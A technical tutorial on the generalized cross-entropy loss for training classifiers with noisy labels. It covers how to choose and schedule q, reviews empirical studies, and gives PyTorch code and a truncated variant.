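Bounds say how bad the result could be. For a flexible enough model we can work out what the result is. Take one picture and suppose that it receives label j a fraction a_j of the time, because of noise or because annotators disagree about it. The average GCE loss on that picture is

Σ_j a_j (1 − u_j^q)/q

Minimising this means maximising Σ a_j u_j^q while the probabilities u_j add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one class to another must gain nothing, so the derivative q a_j u_j^(q−1) must be the same for every class. Solving for u_j gives

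u_j proportional to a_j^(1/(1−q))

As q approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1 and the model reproduces the observed label frequencies. At q = 0.5, the model squares them and rescales the results to sum to 1. As q approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and all the probability goes to the most common label. The most common label gets the highest probability at every q, but for any q above 0 the model is more confident in it than the label frequencies warrant.

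Whether that extra confidence does harm depends on why the labels vary. In both columns below, the top label appears 60% of the time.

| q | p when one other label has 40% | p when nine others share 40% equally |
|---|---|---|
| q → 0 (log loss) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The right-hand column could describe an obvious cat under 40% uniform noise, where the correct probability of "cat" is 1 and GCE at q = 0.7 almost restores it. The left-hand column could describe a picture that experts find ambiguous, where 0.60 is correct and 0.79 is overconfident. GCE uses only the label frequencies, so it sharpens the probabilities in both cases.

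This also shows that the earlier bound is loose. For the obvious cat, the actual excess clean risk is 0.0015 at q = 0.7, where the bound is 0.11, and 0.40 at q = 0.1, where the bound is 5.6.

The same formula appears in work on the α-loss, with α = 1/(1 − q). Sypherd and colleagues call it the α-tilted distribution and prove that it is the unique minimiser. With two classes, the tilt multiplies the log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)), by α, which is 3.3 at q = 0.7. They also prove that the tilt never changes the sign of the log-odds, so the model still picks the more common label. In a reward model the log-odds are the reward gap, so GCE multiplies that gap by α.

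Stretching can counteract label noise, since uniform noise pulls probabilities towards the middle. In *Being Properly Improper*, Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) show that, for two classes, the α that exactly undoes the noise on a given input is the log-odds of its clean probability divided by the log-odds of its noisy one. With 20% uniform noise, a clean probability of 0.6 becomes 0.56, and undoing that takes q = 0.41. A clean probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and needs q = 0.52, while one of 0.99 needs q = 0.71, so no single q exactly corrects all three. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar also prove that some fixed α above 1, and so some q above 0, brings the predictions closer to the clean probabilities on average than log loss does, but their proof doesn't show how to find that value.

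### Is log loss robust too?

If GCE ranks the most common label highest at every q, so does log loss. In *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, Novello and Tonello (2025) conclude that log loss is robust to uniform noise, and that a series of papers, including the 2018 one by Zhang and Sabuncu, were wrong to say otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues had shown that symmetry is sufficient for robustness, but later authors took it to be necessary as well.

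Part of the disagreement is over the definition of noise tolerance. Ghosh and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if the models trained on clean and noisy labels are equally accurate. Zhang and Sabuncu require the model that minimises the risk on clean labels to also minimise it on noisy labels. Under uniform noise, log loss meets only the first definition, because the noise changes the predicted probabilities but not their order.

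Novello and Tonello's argument depends on a model that can match the label frequencies of every input. With a simpler model, log loss can fail badly, as Long and Servedio proved for linear classifiers. A linear classifier cannot adjust its answer to one input without changing its answers to others, so distorted probabilities for some inputs can make it misclassify others. The theorem for symmetric losses holds within any class of models, so it does not have this limitation.

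A loss can have the benefit of full tolerance without being symmetric. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* for losses whose steepest slope between p = 0 and p = 1 is not too many times the shallowest. The best prediction for a mixture of labels is then complete certainty in the most common one, as with MAE. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the steepest slope can be up to 2.25 times the shallowest. The loss −log(p + a) meets this limit when a is at least 0.8.

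GCE fails this test at every q below 1 because its slope p^(q−1) becomes infinite as p approaches 0, so its best prediction always leaves a little probability on the rare labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also attribute overfitting to the infinite slope, arguing that it gives improbable labels too much weight in training. This argument is less convincing, because training acts on the scores, and the gradient of GCE with respect to an example's scores falls to zero as p does.

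### The theorems do not rule out memorisation

The analysis so far treats a picture's labels as frequencies. A real training set usually has one label per picture, with a frequency of 1. Since 1 raised to any power is still 1, the best prediction for the training set is complete certainty in the given label, right or wrong. A network that gives p = 1 to every training label has a loss of zero, the minimum, under log loss, GCE and MAE.

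This does not contradict the theorem about symmetric losses, because the noisy risk is an average over all the ways the noise could have fallen. With ten classes, 40% uniform noise and MAE, a network that has learned the true classes and ignores the wrong labels has a training loss of 0.40, while one that has memorised every label has a training loss of 0. If the noise were applied to the same pictures again, the first network's loss would still be 0.40, but the second's would be 0.62, because its memorised labels would match the new ones only 38% of the time. The first network therefore has the lower noisy risk, but training uses only the original set of labels, on which the second network has the lower loss.

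Zhang and Sabuncu make much the same objection to a rival method, forward correction, which uses a table of error rates to convert the model's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the noisy labels, then applies log loss to those. They note that a network large enough to memorise the training set can minimise the corrected loss by fitting the labels as given. They do not say that their own loss has the same problem.

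Feng and colleagues tested the objection by giving forward correction the exact error rates, which practitioners normally have to estimate. In theory, this should recover the best classifier for clean data. Test accuracy at first rose above that of uncorrected training, but then it fell sharply, and after long training the correction gave no benefit. They attribute the drop to finite data and a network large enough to memorise it. Their experiment did not involve GCE, but the explanation also applies to any loss that is lowest when the model fits every given label.

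### Why high q helps anyway

The choice of q can change how easily training reaches the memorised solution. If a network gives correct labels a p near 1 and wrong labels a p near 0, training with log loss soon moves it away from this state because of the wrong labels. For any q above 0, the weight p^q(1 − p) approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, so the network may stay there for the length of a normal training run even though a solution with lower loss exists.

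In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiments on CIFAR-10, raising q delayed overfitting, and with 20% uniform noise they saw none at q = 0.8 before training converged. In another test, they trained a small network for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, without the usual random changes to the images. But with 40% of the labels wrong, GCE at q = 0.7 ended at 64.8% accuracy, only slightly above log loss at 62.4% and well below MAE at 74.3%. They reported that the model had started to overfit long before the end of training.

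Training can reach the good solution only if the network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones, which it usually does. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports the timing for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. After five epochs, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples when 40% of the labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were corrupted. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation was visible. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 20. After 200 epochs, the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) gives a theoretical account of the same two stages.

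No theorem guarantees that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones on every task, and the order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones in the early epochs, and the difference was larger when fewer answers were wrong. These networks used the whole dataset at every step. A three-layer network trained in the same way on MNIST showed a similar early order, so the cause is not just the arithmetic. If a network fits wrong labels first, GCE could make the problem worse. Its weight rises with p until p reaches q/(1 + q), so among examples that the model has barely learned, the ones with wrong labels would get more weight.

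## Choosing q

GCE's guarantees of robustness to label noise improve as q rises, but training becomes slower and sometimes fails. This trade-off doesn't determine a specific value of q, so the practical way to choose one is to try several on the data. When the labelling errors are close to uniform, even a validation set with noisy labels is good enough to compare values of q.

### A procedure

1. Draw a few hundred training examples at random and relabel them carefully. The share of original labels that turn out to be wrong is an estimate of the noise rate η. If 60 out of 200 are wrong, η is about 30%, with a margin of 6 points either way. Note which classes the errors connect.
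2. Note the number of classes and how well the starting model already does the task.
3. Set aside about a tenth of the data for validation and pick four or five values of q, always including log loss. For ten to a hundred classes, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are reasonable. For a thousand or more, start with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
4. Train one model at each value with everything else fixed, and keep each model from the epoch with its highest validation accuracy.
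5. Repeat log loss and the best two values with new random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. Keep log loss unless GCE beats it by clearly more than repeated runs differ from one another.

The relabelling has to be more accurate than the original labelling. The CIFAR-10 workers in the study by Wei and colleagues had an error rate of 17% to 18%. If one of them checked a dataset with 10% wrong labels, about a quarter of the labels would appear to be wrong. An expert or a majority vote gives a better estimate of the noise rate, and the relabelled examples can then serve as a small clean validation set, provided they stay out of training.

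### What moves the choice up or down

A higher noise rate favours a higher q, because more of the examples with low p have wrong labels. Longer training also favours a higher q, because it gives the model more time to fit those labels. Ou and Zhang made log loss robust by changing only the learning-rate schedule, so a q chosen under one schedule may not suit another.

A larger number of classes favours a lower q. Since p starts near 1/c in an untrained model, GCE at first multiplies the log-loss gradient by about c^(−q):

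| Classes | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |
| 2,731 | 0.45 | 0.042 | 0.0039 | 0.0004 |

By this measure, training with q = 0.7 on 100 classes starts about as slowly as training with q = 0.41 on 2,731. This comparison helps in choosing which values to try, but it is not a rule for converting q from one number of classes to another, because it would also equate 0.7 on 10 classes with 0.35 on 100, and 0.7 has worked well on both.

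A higher q is more practical when the starting model is good. If the model already gives most correct labels a p of 0.5, q = 0.7 keeps 62% of their log-loss gradient from the first step. A pretrained image network with a new output layer still starts with p near 1/c, although its existing features should help p rise sooner. A low starting p is also a concern for language models, and Lin and Ie had to use a q as low as 0.25 to get a small one to start learning.

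A lower q is also safer if people will rely on the model's probabilities, because GCE makes them more extreme than the label frequencies.

### Compare accuracies, not losses

The loss for the same prediction falls as q rises, so losses at different values of q can't be compared directly. With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the lowest average log loss that any model can expect on the validation labels is 1.55. A model that has learned nothing and gives every class 10% has a loss of 0.90 at q = 1. Selecting the model with the smallest validation loss would therefore favor the one that has learned nothing.

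Scoring every model with log loss on the noisy labels favours a low q, because log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities reproduce the noise. The ideal model at q = 0.7 gives an obvious cat a 99.8% probability of being a cat, and its average log loss on the noisy labels is 3.47. The ideal model under log loss scores 1.55, although both models predict the right class every time.

Accuracy avoids both problems because it depends only on the model's top-ranked class. The validation loss is still useful for monitoring a single run, where q stays the same.

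### Validation with noisy labels

The error rate is a symmetric loss. Whatever class the model names, it is wrong for all but one of the c possible labels. Under uniform noise, the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues therefore applies to it, and the model with the higher true accuracy also has the higher expected accuracy on noisy labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the relation between the two error rates. In terms of accuracy, it is

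noisy accuracy = η/(c − 1) + (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × true accuracy

With ten classes and η = 0.4, a true accuracy of 87% becomes 52.8% when measured on noisy labels, and 82% becomes 50.0%. When Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with 36% uniform noise, its accuracies on clean and noisy labels stayed close to this linear relationship throughout training.

Recovering the models' true accuracy requires knowing η, but ranking the models does not. In the example above, someone who believed η was 0.35 would convert 52.8% into a true accuracy of 80%.

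Because noise shrinks the five-point gap to 2.8 points, a small validation set can easily rank the models in the wrong order by chance. The size needed depends on how often the models disagree. Suppose the better model alone is right on 10% of the pictures, and the worse model alone on 5%. The better model would then score higher 98% of the time on a set of about 500 noisy examples or about 240 clean ones. All the models should be tested on the same examples, because if each had its own validation set, each set would need about 2,600.

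Detecting a one-point gap with the same amount of disagreement takes far more data, about 12,500 noisy examples. At 80% noise, even the five-point gap takes about 5,600. Without a set that large, it makes more sense to treat the values of q as tied than to trust a lead of a few tenths of a point.

Chen, Ye and colleagues are more optimistic about small validation sets in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). They prove that, with 99% probability, a model's measured accuracy on 1,000 noisy examples overstates its expected noisy accuracy by at most 4.8 points. That margin is wider than the 2.8-point gap in the example and corresponds to 8.6 points of true accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) reports that accuracy on small noisy validation sets correlated very weakly with accuracy on clean test data.

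Class-dependent noise removes the guarantee. Suppose cats and dogs swap labels 40% of the time while frogs and ships keep theirs. A model that calls a cat a dog still matches the label 40% of the time, compared with 60% for the right answer. Calling a frog a ship never matches, while the right answer always does. Five cat–dog mistakes therefore lower noisy accuracy no more than one frog–ship mistake, so a model that has learned the annotators' confusion loses little noisy accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier still has the highest noisy accuracy as long as the correct label remains the most common one in every class, but their proof does not cover how noisy accuracy ranks imperfect models.

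In practice, the damage from selecting by noisy accuracy varies. With 42% of labels flipped between pairs of classes, Toner and Storkey found that choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy accuracy lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. For a neural network on the same data, the noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. They also tested six losses, including GCE, on ten noisy datasets. In 93% of cases, stopping at the best noisy accuracy did as well as stopping at the best clean accuracy, within the variation between runs. This result may not carry over to choosing q, because models from neighbouring epochs are probably more alike than models trained at different q.

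*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two training methods on a validation set with 40% noise and found that their ranking depended strongly on how the errors arose. Relabelling a tenth of the set, suspect labels first, reduced the bias. If the sample from step 1 shows that errors cluster between similar classes, clean validation labels are worth obtaining.

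### Where the default of 0.7 came from

Many users of GCE set q to 0.7 because Zhang and Sabuncu did. In 2018 they trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at several values of q, with clean labels and with uniform noise. Raising q slowed training and lowered accuracy on clean labels, but on noisy labels it improved accuracy until q became so high that the network had trouble learning. They report that above some threshold of q, the network did not overfit before training converged, and that this threshold rose with the noise rate.

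Their example is q = 0.8 at 20% noise, but they also saw no overfitting at q = 0.7 with noise rates up to 50%. The 0.8 therefore seems to be a value that was high enough, not a measurement of the threshold. They settled on 0.7 as a compromise between speed and robustness and used it in all their remaining experiments, without tuning it for each dataset or noise rate. These are their average test accuracies over five runs with uniform noise:

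| Dataset | Noise rate | Log loss | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 81.9% | 87.1% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.1% | 82.5% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 53.8% | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 58.7% | 66.8% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 48.2% | 61.8% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 37.4% | 53.2% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 18.1% | 29.2% | 3.8% |

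GCE beat log loss in every row by more than the variation between runs. Its lead was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, ranging from 0.1 points at 20% noise to 1.8 points at 80%.

Zhang and Sabuncu took each result from the epoch with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set, so log loss also benefited from early stopping. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, instead trained a smaller ResNet for 150 epochs on the full training set. On CIFAR-10 with a nominal 40% uniform noise, their GCE model reached 87.3% accuracy, about the same as in the 2018 paper, but log loss reached only 67.9%, so GCE led by 19 points instead of 5. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a comparison without early stopping for log loss can greatly overstate GCE's value.

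Nominal noise rates also need checking before comparison with an estimate from relabelling. For a nominal rate of 40%, Li, Xia and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels with random draws from all the classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, this made 36% of the labels wrong.

### Sign language with 2,731 classes

In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (September 2026), Shitara and Ochiai tested q on a task with far more classes. They trained models to name the sign in a short video, using ASL Citizen, a dataset of 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs, or about 30 per sign. They added uniform noise to 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels, kept the validation labels clean, and tested the models on videos of people who did not appear in the training or validation videos.

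They searched for q on ST-GCN, a network that works from a skeleton of the signer's body. They left out q = 1 because they expected its gradients to vanish. These are the test accuracies from single runs:

| Noise rate | Log loss | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8% | 55.6% | 54.0% | 52.7% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 56.2% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 35.4% | 29.4% | 54.3% | 40.6% |

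At 10% noise, the usual default of q = 0.7 did 8 points worse than log loss. Shitara and Ochiai attribute this to the tiny gradients at the start of training. At 20% noise, q = 0.7 beat log loss but did much worse than q = 0.4.

They attribute the poor result for q = 0.1 at 20% noise to overfitting, because the loss at that q is close to log loss. This does not explain why q = 0.1 did 6 points worse than log loss, which should overfit at least as much. Much of the difference may be due to chance. With a different robust loss at the same noise rate, repeating a run with the same seed and settings changed the accuracy by up to 9.4 points.

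Shitara and Ochiai then trained the chosen settings with three new seeds. At 20% noise, GCE averaged 46.2% and log loss 36.2%, so GCE's lead fell from 18.9 points in the search to 10.0. The GCE runs ranged from 43.7% to 51.1%. A setting often wins a search partly by luck, so the procedure above ends with new runs.

The chosen q did not always work on other networks. At 20% noise, q = 0.4 also worked on Video Swin-T, which uses the video images directly, and raised test accuracy from 46.4% to 55.1%. On SPOTER, another skeleton-based network, q = 0.4 failed to converge and reached 33.9% accuracy on the validation set, compared with 44.1% for log loss. Shitara and Ochiai therefore switched to q = 0.1 for SPOTER, which gave 41.6% accuracy on the test set, compared with 35.1% for log loss.

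They also tested symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a multiple of MAE to log loss. With the constants they used, it is

−α log p + 4β(1 − p)

Symmetric cross-entropy with α = 0.1 and β = 1 beat log loss on all three networks at both non-zero noise rates. GCE did better still in five of those six comparisons, but only with q chosen for the noise rate and, in SPOTER's case, for the network. One setting of symmetric cross-entropy may have worked so widely because its log-loss term keeps the gradient on the labelled class's logit at a magnitude of at least α(1 − p), however low p is. Symmetric cross-entropy can still fail with a bad setting, and at α = 6 and β = 1 its accuracy stayed below 0.2%. It is probably the safer choice on a task like this for someone who can do only one or two training runs.

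More accurate models were not always better calibrated. At 20% noise, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ST-GCN was 0.37 for GCE, 0.28 for log loss and 0.24 for symmetric cross-entropy.

Shitara and Ochiai also tried GCE as an extra loss in a system that recognises continuous signing. The system's main loss kept training going, and even q = 1 worked. The word error rate was 25.7% at q = 0.1 and between 23.8% and 24.0% at 0.4, 0.7 and 1. It was 26.7% with log loss as the extra loss at the same weight.

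That advantage came largely from the size of the gradients. At the start of training, the gradient of log loss was about 150 times that of GCE at q = 0.7. When Shitara and Ochiai cut the weight of log loss to a tenth, the error rate fell to 23.4%, slightly better than GCE's 23.9% at q = 0.7. These were single runs, but they show why a fair comparison also needs a separately tuned weight for log loss when GCE is one of several loss terms.

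### Changing q during training

A low q helps most early in training, when p is low for nearly every example, and a high q helps most later, when the model begins to fit wrong labels. Li, Xia and colleagues therefore raise q linearly from a starting value to 1.5. In a 150-epoch run that starts at q = 0.6, q passes 1 at about epoch 67. Above q = 1, GCE gives examples with low p even less weight than MAE does. At q = 1.5, the weight is largest at p = 0.6.

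They compared this schedule with a fixed q, chosen on a noisy validation set to be 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for CIFAR-100. At 40% uniform noise, the schedule raised accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-100. At 80% noise, the gains were 4.3 and 8.7 points.

The schedule may also make accuracy less sensitive to the choice of q. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise that depended on the individual image, moving a fixed q between 0.85 and 0.95 changed accuracy by 8 points. With Li, Xia and colleagues' full method, which adds a term that encourages confidence in the model's top class, moving the starting q between 0.75 and 0.85 changed accuracy by only about 1 point. Someone still has to choose the starting q, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across their datasets. None of those datasets had more than a hundred classes. With 2,731 classes, a starting q of 0.6 would make the initial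 gradient less than 1% of the log-loss gradient, so the schedule would have to start much lower.

Another option is to learn q from data. Minimising the training loss over q would not work, because training could always reduce the loss by pushing q to its upper limit, without improving the model. Da Costa and Modenesi instead chose q on a small clean validation set, with a mild preference for log loss. They trained a small network on an artificial three-class problem and averaged the results over eight runs. Converted to GCE's q, the learned values were 0.67 with clean labels, 0.83 at 20% noise and 0.92 at 40%. Accuracy was 8.1 points higher than with log loss at 20% noise and 11.6 points higher at 40%.

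With clean labels, the validation results barely changed with q, and da Costa and Modenesi warn that the learned value was close to arbitrary. A learned q of 0.67 is therefore not evidence that a dataset is noisy. Da Costa and Modenesi also suggest a schedule that raises their index from 1, but for GCE the index has to fall from 1. *Learning Adaptive Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) presents an earlier method for automatically tuning the settings of robust losses.

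### How far 0.7 carries over

The values that these studies selected cover most of the range from 0 to 1:

| Study and task | Classes | Noise rate | Selected q |
|---|---|---|---|
| da Costa and Modenesi, artificial data | 3 | 0%, 20%, 40% | 0.67, 0.83, 0.92 |
| Li, Xia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% to 80% | 0.9 |
| Li, Xia and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20% to 80% | 0.7 |
| Shitara and Ochiai, ST-GCN | 2,731 | 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
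| Shitara and Ochiai, SPOTER | 2,731 | 20% | 0.1 |

The selected q tends to fall as the number of classes grows and to rise with the noise rate, as expected from the gradient weights. The studies also differ in their networks, training schedules and kinds of noise, so the table cannot show how much each factor matters. Bondugula and colleagues used cross-validation instead of a universal default, testing eight values equivalent to q between 0.09 and 0.95.

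For image classification with ten to a hundred classes and 20% to 60% roughly uniform noise, q = 0.7 is a good first value. It may be somewhat low for ten classes, but it still worked well there in the 2018 results. With thousands of classes and a model trained from scratch, 0.7 is a poor default, and 0.1 to 0.4 is a better range. With nearly clean labels, there is little reason to expect any q to improve on log loss.

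Running log loss alongside GCE also protects against cases where GCE fails completely. On a noisy version of EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, Toner and Storkey's GCE models reached at most about 15% accuracy, while log loss reached about 92%.

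## Running the training, with and without a cut-off for suspect labels

Once q is chosen, most of an existing log-loss training program can stay the same. The loss function changes, and the learning rate may need to change too. Two further options are to train with log loss before switching to GCE and, after a first phase, to stop training on labels that the model still gives a low probability.

### Code for the loss

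This version is for PyTorch, a common deep-learning library. It takes the raw scores, not probabilities:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def gce_loss(scores, labels, q=0.7):
    log_p = F.log_softmax(scores.float(), dim=1)
    log_p = log_p.gather(1, labels[:, None]).squeeze(1)
    if q < 1e-6:
        return -log_p.mean()
    return -(torch.expm1(q * log_p) / q).mean()
```

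`log_softmax` computes the log probabilities directly from the scores, and `gather` picks out the one for each example's label. Since p^q = exp(q log p) and `expm1(x)` is exp(x) − 1, the last line computes (1 − p^q)/q.

The obvious alternative, computing p with softmax and raising it to the power q, can ruin a training run. If the label's score is more than about 100 below the top score, p is too small for a 32-bit number and becomes exactly 0. In the 16-bit format float16, a difference of about 17 is enough. The true gradient of such an example is practically zero, but the slope of p^q at 0 is infinite and softmax's slope there is 0, so the program multiplies infinity by zero and gets NaN ("not a number"). A single NaN in a batch spreads to all the parameters at the next step.

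A common remedy is to clamp p to at least 10⁻⁷, for example. This prevents the NaN but also removes the gradient of any example below the limit. At q = 0.7 this hardly matters, because GCE gives such an example almost no weight anyway. At q = 0.1, an example just below 10⁻⁷ would otherwise keep about 20% of its log-loss gradient.

Very small values of q cause a different error. Near 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so 1 − exp(q log p) loses most of its digits. At q = 10⁻⁶ and p = 0.5 it gives a loss of about 0.715 instead of 0.693, and at q = 10⁻⁸ it gives 0. The error affects the reported loss but not the gradient. `expm1` avoids the problem, and the separate branch prevents a division by zero at q = 0.

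Two quick tests will catch most mistakes. They use log probabilities as scores, because softmax turns these back into the original probabilities:

```python
probs = torch.tensor([[0.7, 0.3], [0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]])
print(gce_loss(probs.log(), torch.tensor([0, 1, 0, 1])))  # 0.3453

probs = torch.tensor([[0.01, 0.99]])
for q in (0, 0.3, 0.7, 1):
    print(gce_loss(probs.log(), torch.tensor([0]), q))
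# 4.61, 2.50, 1.37, 0.99
```

The first set of values is a published example from the manual page *loss_categorical_generalized_cross_entropy*, which describes a GCE function in Keras, another deep-learning library. The second set matches the table of losses in the first section. According to Posit's *Computes the generalized cross entropy loss*, q defaults to 0.5 in the Keras function, so anyone reproducing the 2018 experiments has to set it to 0.7.

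The Keras function also expects probabilities, whereas the code above expects scores. Keras' *Probabilistic losses* recommends passing raw scores to its binary log loss, and the TensorFlow documentation notes that this may be more numerically stable. The GCE function has no such option, so the model must end in a softmax layer. Passing probabilities to the code above applies softmax twice. With ten classes, p then cannot exceed 0.23, and the loss at q = 0.7 cannot fall below 0.91.

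### Learning rate and stopping

With plain stochastic gradient descent at q = 0.7, multiplying the loss by about 3 raises the largest weight from 0.32 to 1, its value under log loss. Ou and Zhang rescaled all their losses this way before comparing them, because otherwise changing the loss also changes the effective learning rate. Tripling the learning rate has nearly the same effect, but it does not restore the balance between the loss gradient and weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step. The scale of the loss matters little with the Adam optimiser, because Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size.

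On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu used the same learning rates for every loss. They trained for 120 epochs, starting at 0.01 and dividing the rate by 10 after 40 epochs and again after 80. Tuning the rate separately for log loss and GCE is better, because Ou and Zhang could make log loss look robust on noisy MNIST just by changing a constant learning rate.

Validation accuracy shows when to stop, as in the procedure for choosing q, and training accuracy can also show that the model is fitting wrong labels. If 30% of the training labels are wrong, a model that predicts the true class of every example has a training accuracy of only 70%. A training accuracy of 85% would mean that the model has fitted at least half of the wrong labels. But a training accuracy of 70% does not show that it has avoided them, because it may have fitted some wrong labels and missed some correct ones.

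### Starting with log loss

Training with log loss for a few epochs and then switching to GCE avoids GCE's slow start, if the switch comes before the model starts to memorise. The reported loss drops at the switch (from 0.69 to 0.55 for an example at p = 0.5) only because the scale changes. With Adam, the steps shrink for a while because the running averages still reflect the larger log-loss gradients.

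In *NLKI*, Dutta, Mukherjee and Ghosal (2025) used this approach to train three small models that answer questions about pictures. They trained with log loss for two epochs, then switched to a robust loss without changing the batch size, optimiser or learning-rate schedule. They put the label noise in two of their datasets, CRIC and A-OKVQA, at 10% to 30%. When they checked 1,000 examples from each by hand, they found about 18% wrong labels in CRIC and 9% wrong or ambiguous answers in A-OKVQA. The third dataset, e-SNLI-VE, has less noise; its task is to decide whether a sentence agrees with a picture.

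Their GCE condition was a mixture of 0.4 parts log loss and 0.6 parts GCE at q = 0.7, with 0.9 parts log loss for e-SNLI-VE. These are the accuracies:

| Dataset | Model | Log loss | Symmetric cross-entropy | Log loss + GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIC | ViLT | 75.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| CRIC | VisualBERT | 64.7% | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| CRIC | FLAVA | 75.0% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| A-OKVQA | ViLT | 28.2% | 33.5% | 32.3% |
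| A-OKVQA | VisualBERT | 35.4% | 40.1% | 38.5% |
| A-OKVQA | FLAVA | 47.9% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| e-SNLI-VE | ViLT | 78.5% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| e-SNLI-VE | VisualBERT | 78.8% | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| e-SNLI-VE | FLAVA | 81.5% | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The mixture gained between 0.2 and 4.2 points in five of the six comparisons on the noisier datasets and lost 1.4 points in the other. Symmetric cross-entropy beat it in all six. A likely reason is that the mixture is still close to log loss. An example at p = 0.01 keeps 42% of its log-loss gradient under the mixture, against 4% under GCE alone, and its gradient with respect to the logit is 4.4 times that of an example at p = 0.9. With the constants that Dutta and colleagues used, symmetric cross-entropy reduces that ratio to 0.37. The table is therefore weak evidence of how pure GCE would have done. It also doesn't show whether the two epochs of log loss helped,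 because there was no run without them.

GCE approaches log loss as q nears 0 and becomes MAE at q = 1, but the paper reverses these limits, which matters to anyone copying its settings. Raising q from 0.7 to 0.95 brings the GCE part of the mixture closer to MAE. The paper suggests that this change brings the mixture closer to log loss.

### Truncated GCE

Even at a high q, a wrong label keeps a small pull. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore proposed a second loss, truncated GCE, that removes the pull altogether below a threshold k:

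L_trunc(p) = L_q(p) if p > k, and L_q(k) if p ≤ k

With q = 0.7 and k = 0.5, the loss is a constant 0.549 for every label with p at or below 0.5. Its gradient there is zero, so these examples have no effect on training.

Truncation also gives a tighter guarantee than plain GCE, because the guarantee depends on how much the sum of the loss over all possible labels can vary. At k = 0.5, at most one class can have a probability above the threshold, so with ten classes the other nine contribute exactly 0.549 each, and the tenth contributes between 0 and 0.549. The sum therefore varies by at most 0.549, compared with 1.42 for plain GCE at the same q. With a hundred classes, the range is still 0.549, compared with 4.26 for plain GCE. Zhang and Sabuncu show that truncation narrows the range whenever k is at least 0.3, or at least 0.2 with ten or more classes.

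With ten classes and 40% uniform noise, the narrower range lowers the earlier derivation's limit on the excess clean risk from 0.11 to 0.044. Part of that drop is a change of scale, because the largest possible loss also falls, from 1.43 to 0.549. The error rate is a fairer comparison. If the classes are perfectly distinguishable, each error has a loss of exactly 0.549 under truncated GCE, so the best model for the noisy labels is wrong on at most 8% of pictures, compared with at most 21% under plain GCE.

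In practice, truncated GCE cannot start training from scratch. A new network with ten classes gives nearly every label a p of about 0.1, so at k = 0.5 almost no example has a nonzero gradient. The few labels with p above 0.5 are no more likely to be correct than the rest.

### Alternating between training and dropping

The way around this is to decide separately which examples to use. Give each example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and minimise

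Σ w_i (L_q(p_i) − L_q(k))

over both the model and the weights. If the model is fixed, the bracket is negative for every example with p above k, so the best weight is 1. For every example with p below k it is positive, so the best weight is 0. With those weights, the sum equals the total truncated GCE minus a constant. If the weights are fixed instead, L_q(k) no longer matters, and what remains is ordinary GCE training on the examples with weight 1. The algorithm alternates between the two:

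1. Train with plain GCE on all the examples until the model has learnt the main patterns.
2. Compute p for every training example and drop those at or below k.
3. Train with plain GCE on the rest for several epochs.
4. Return to step 2, including the examples dropped earlier.

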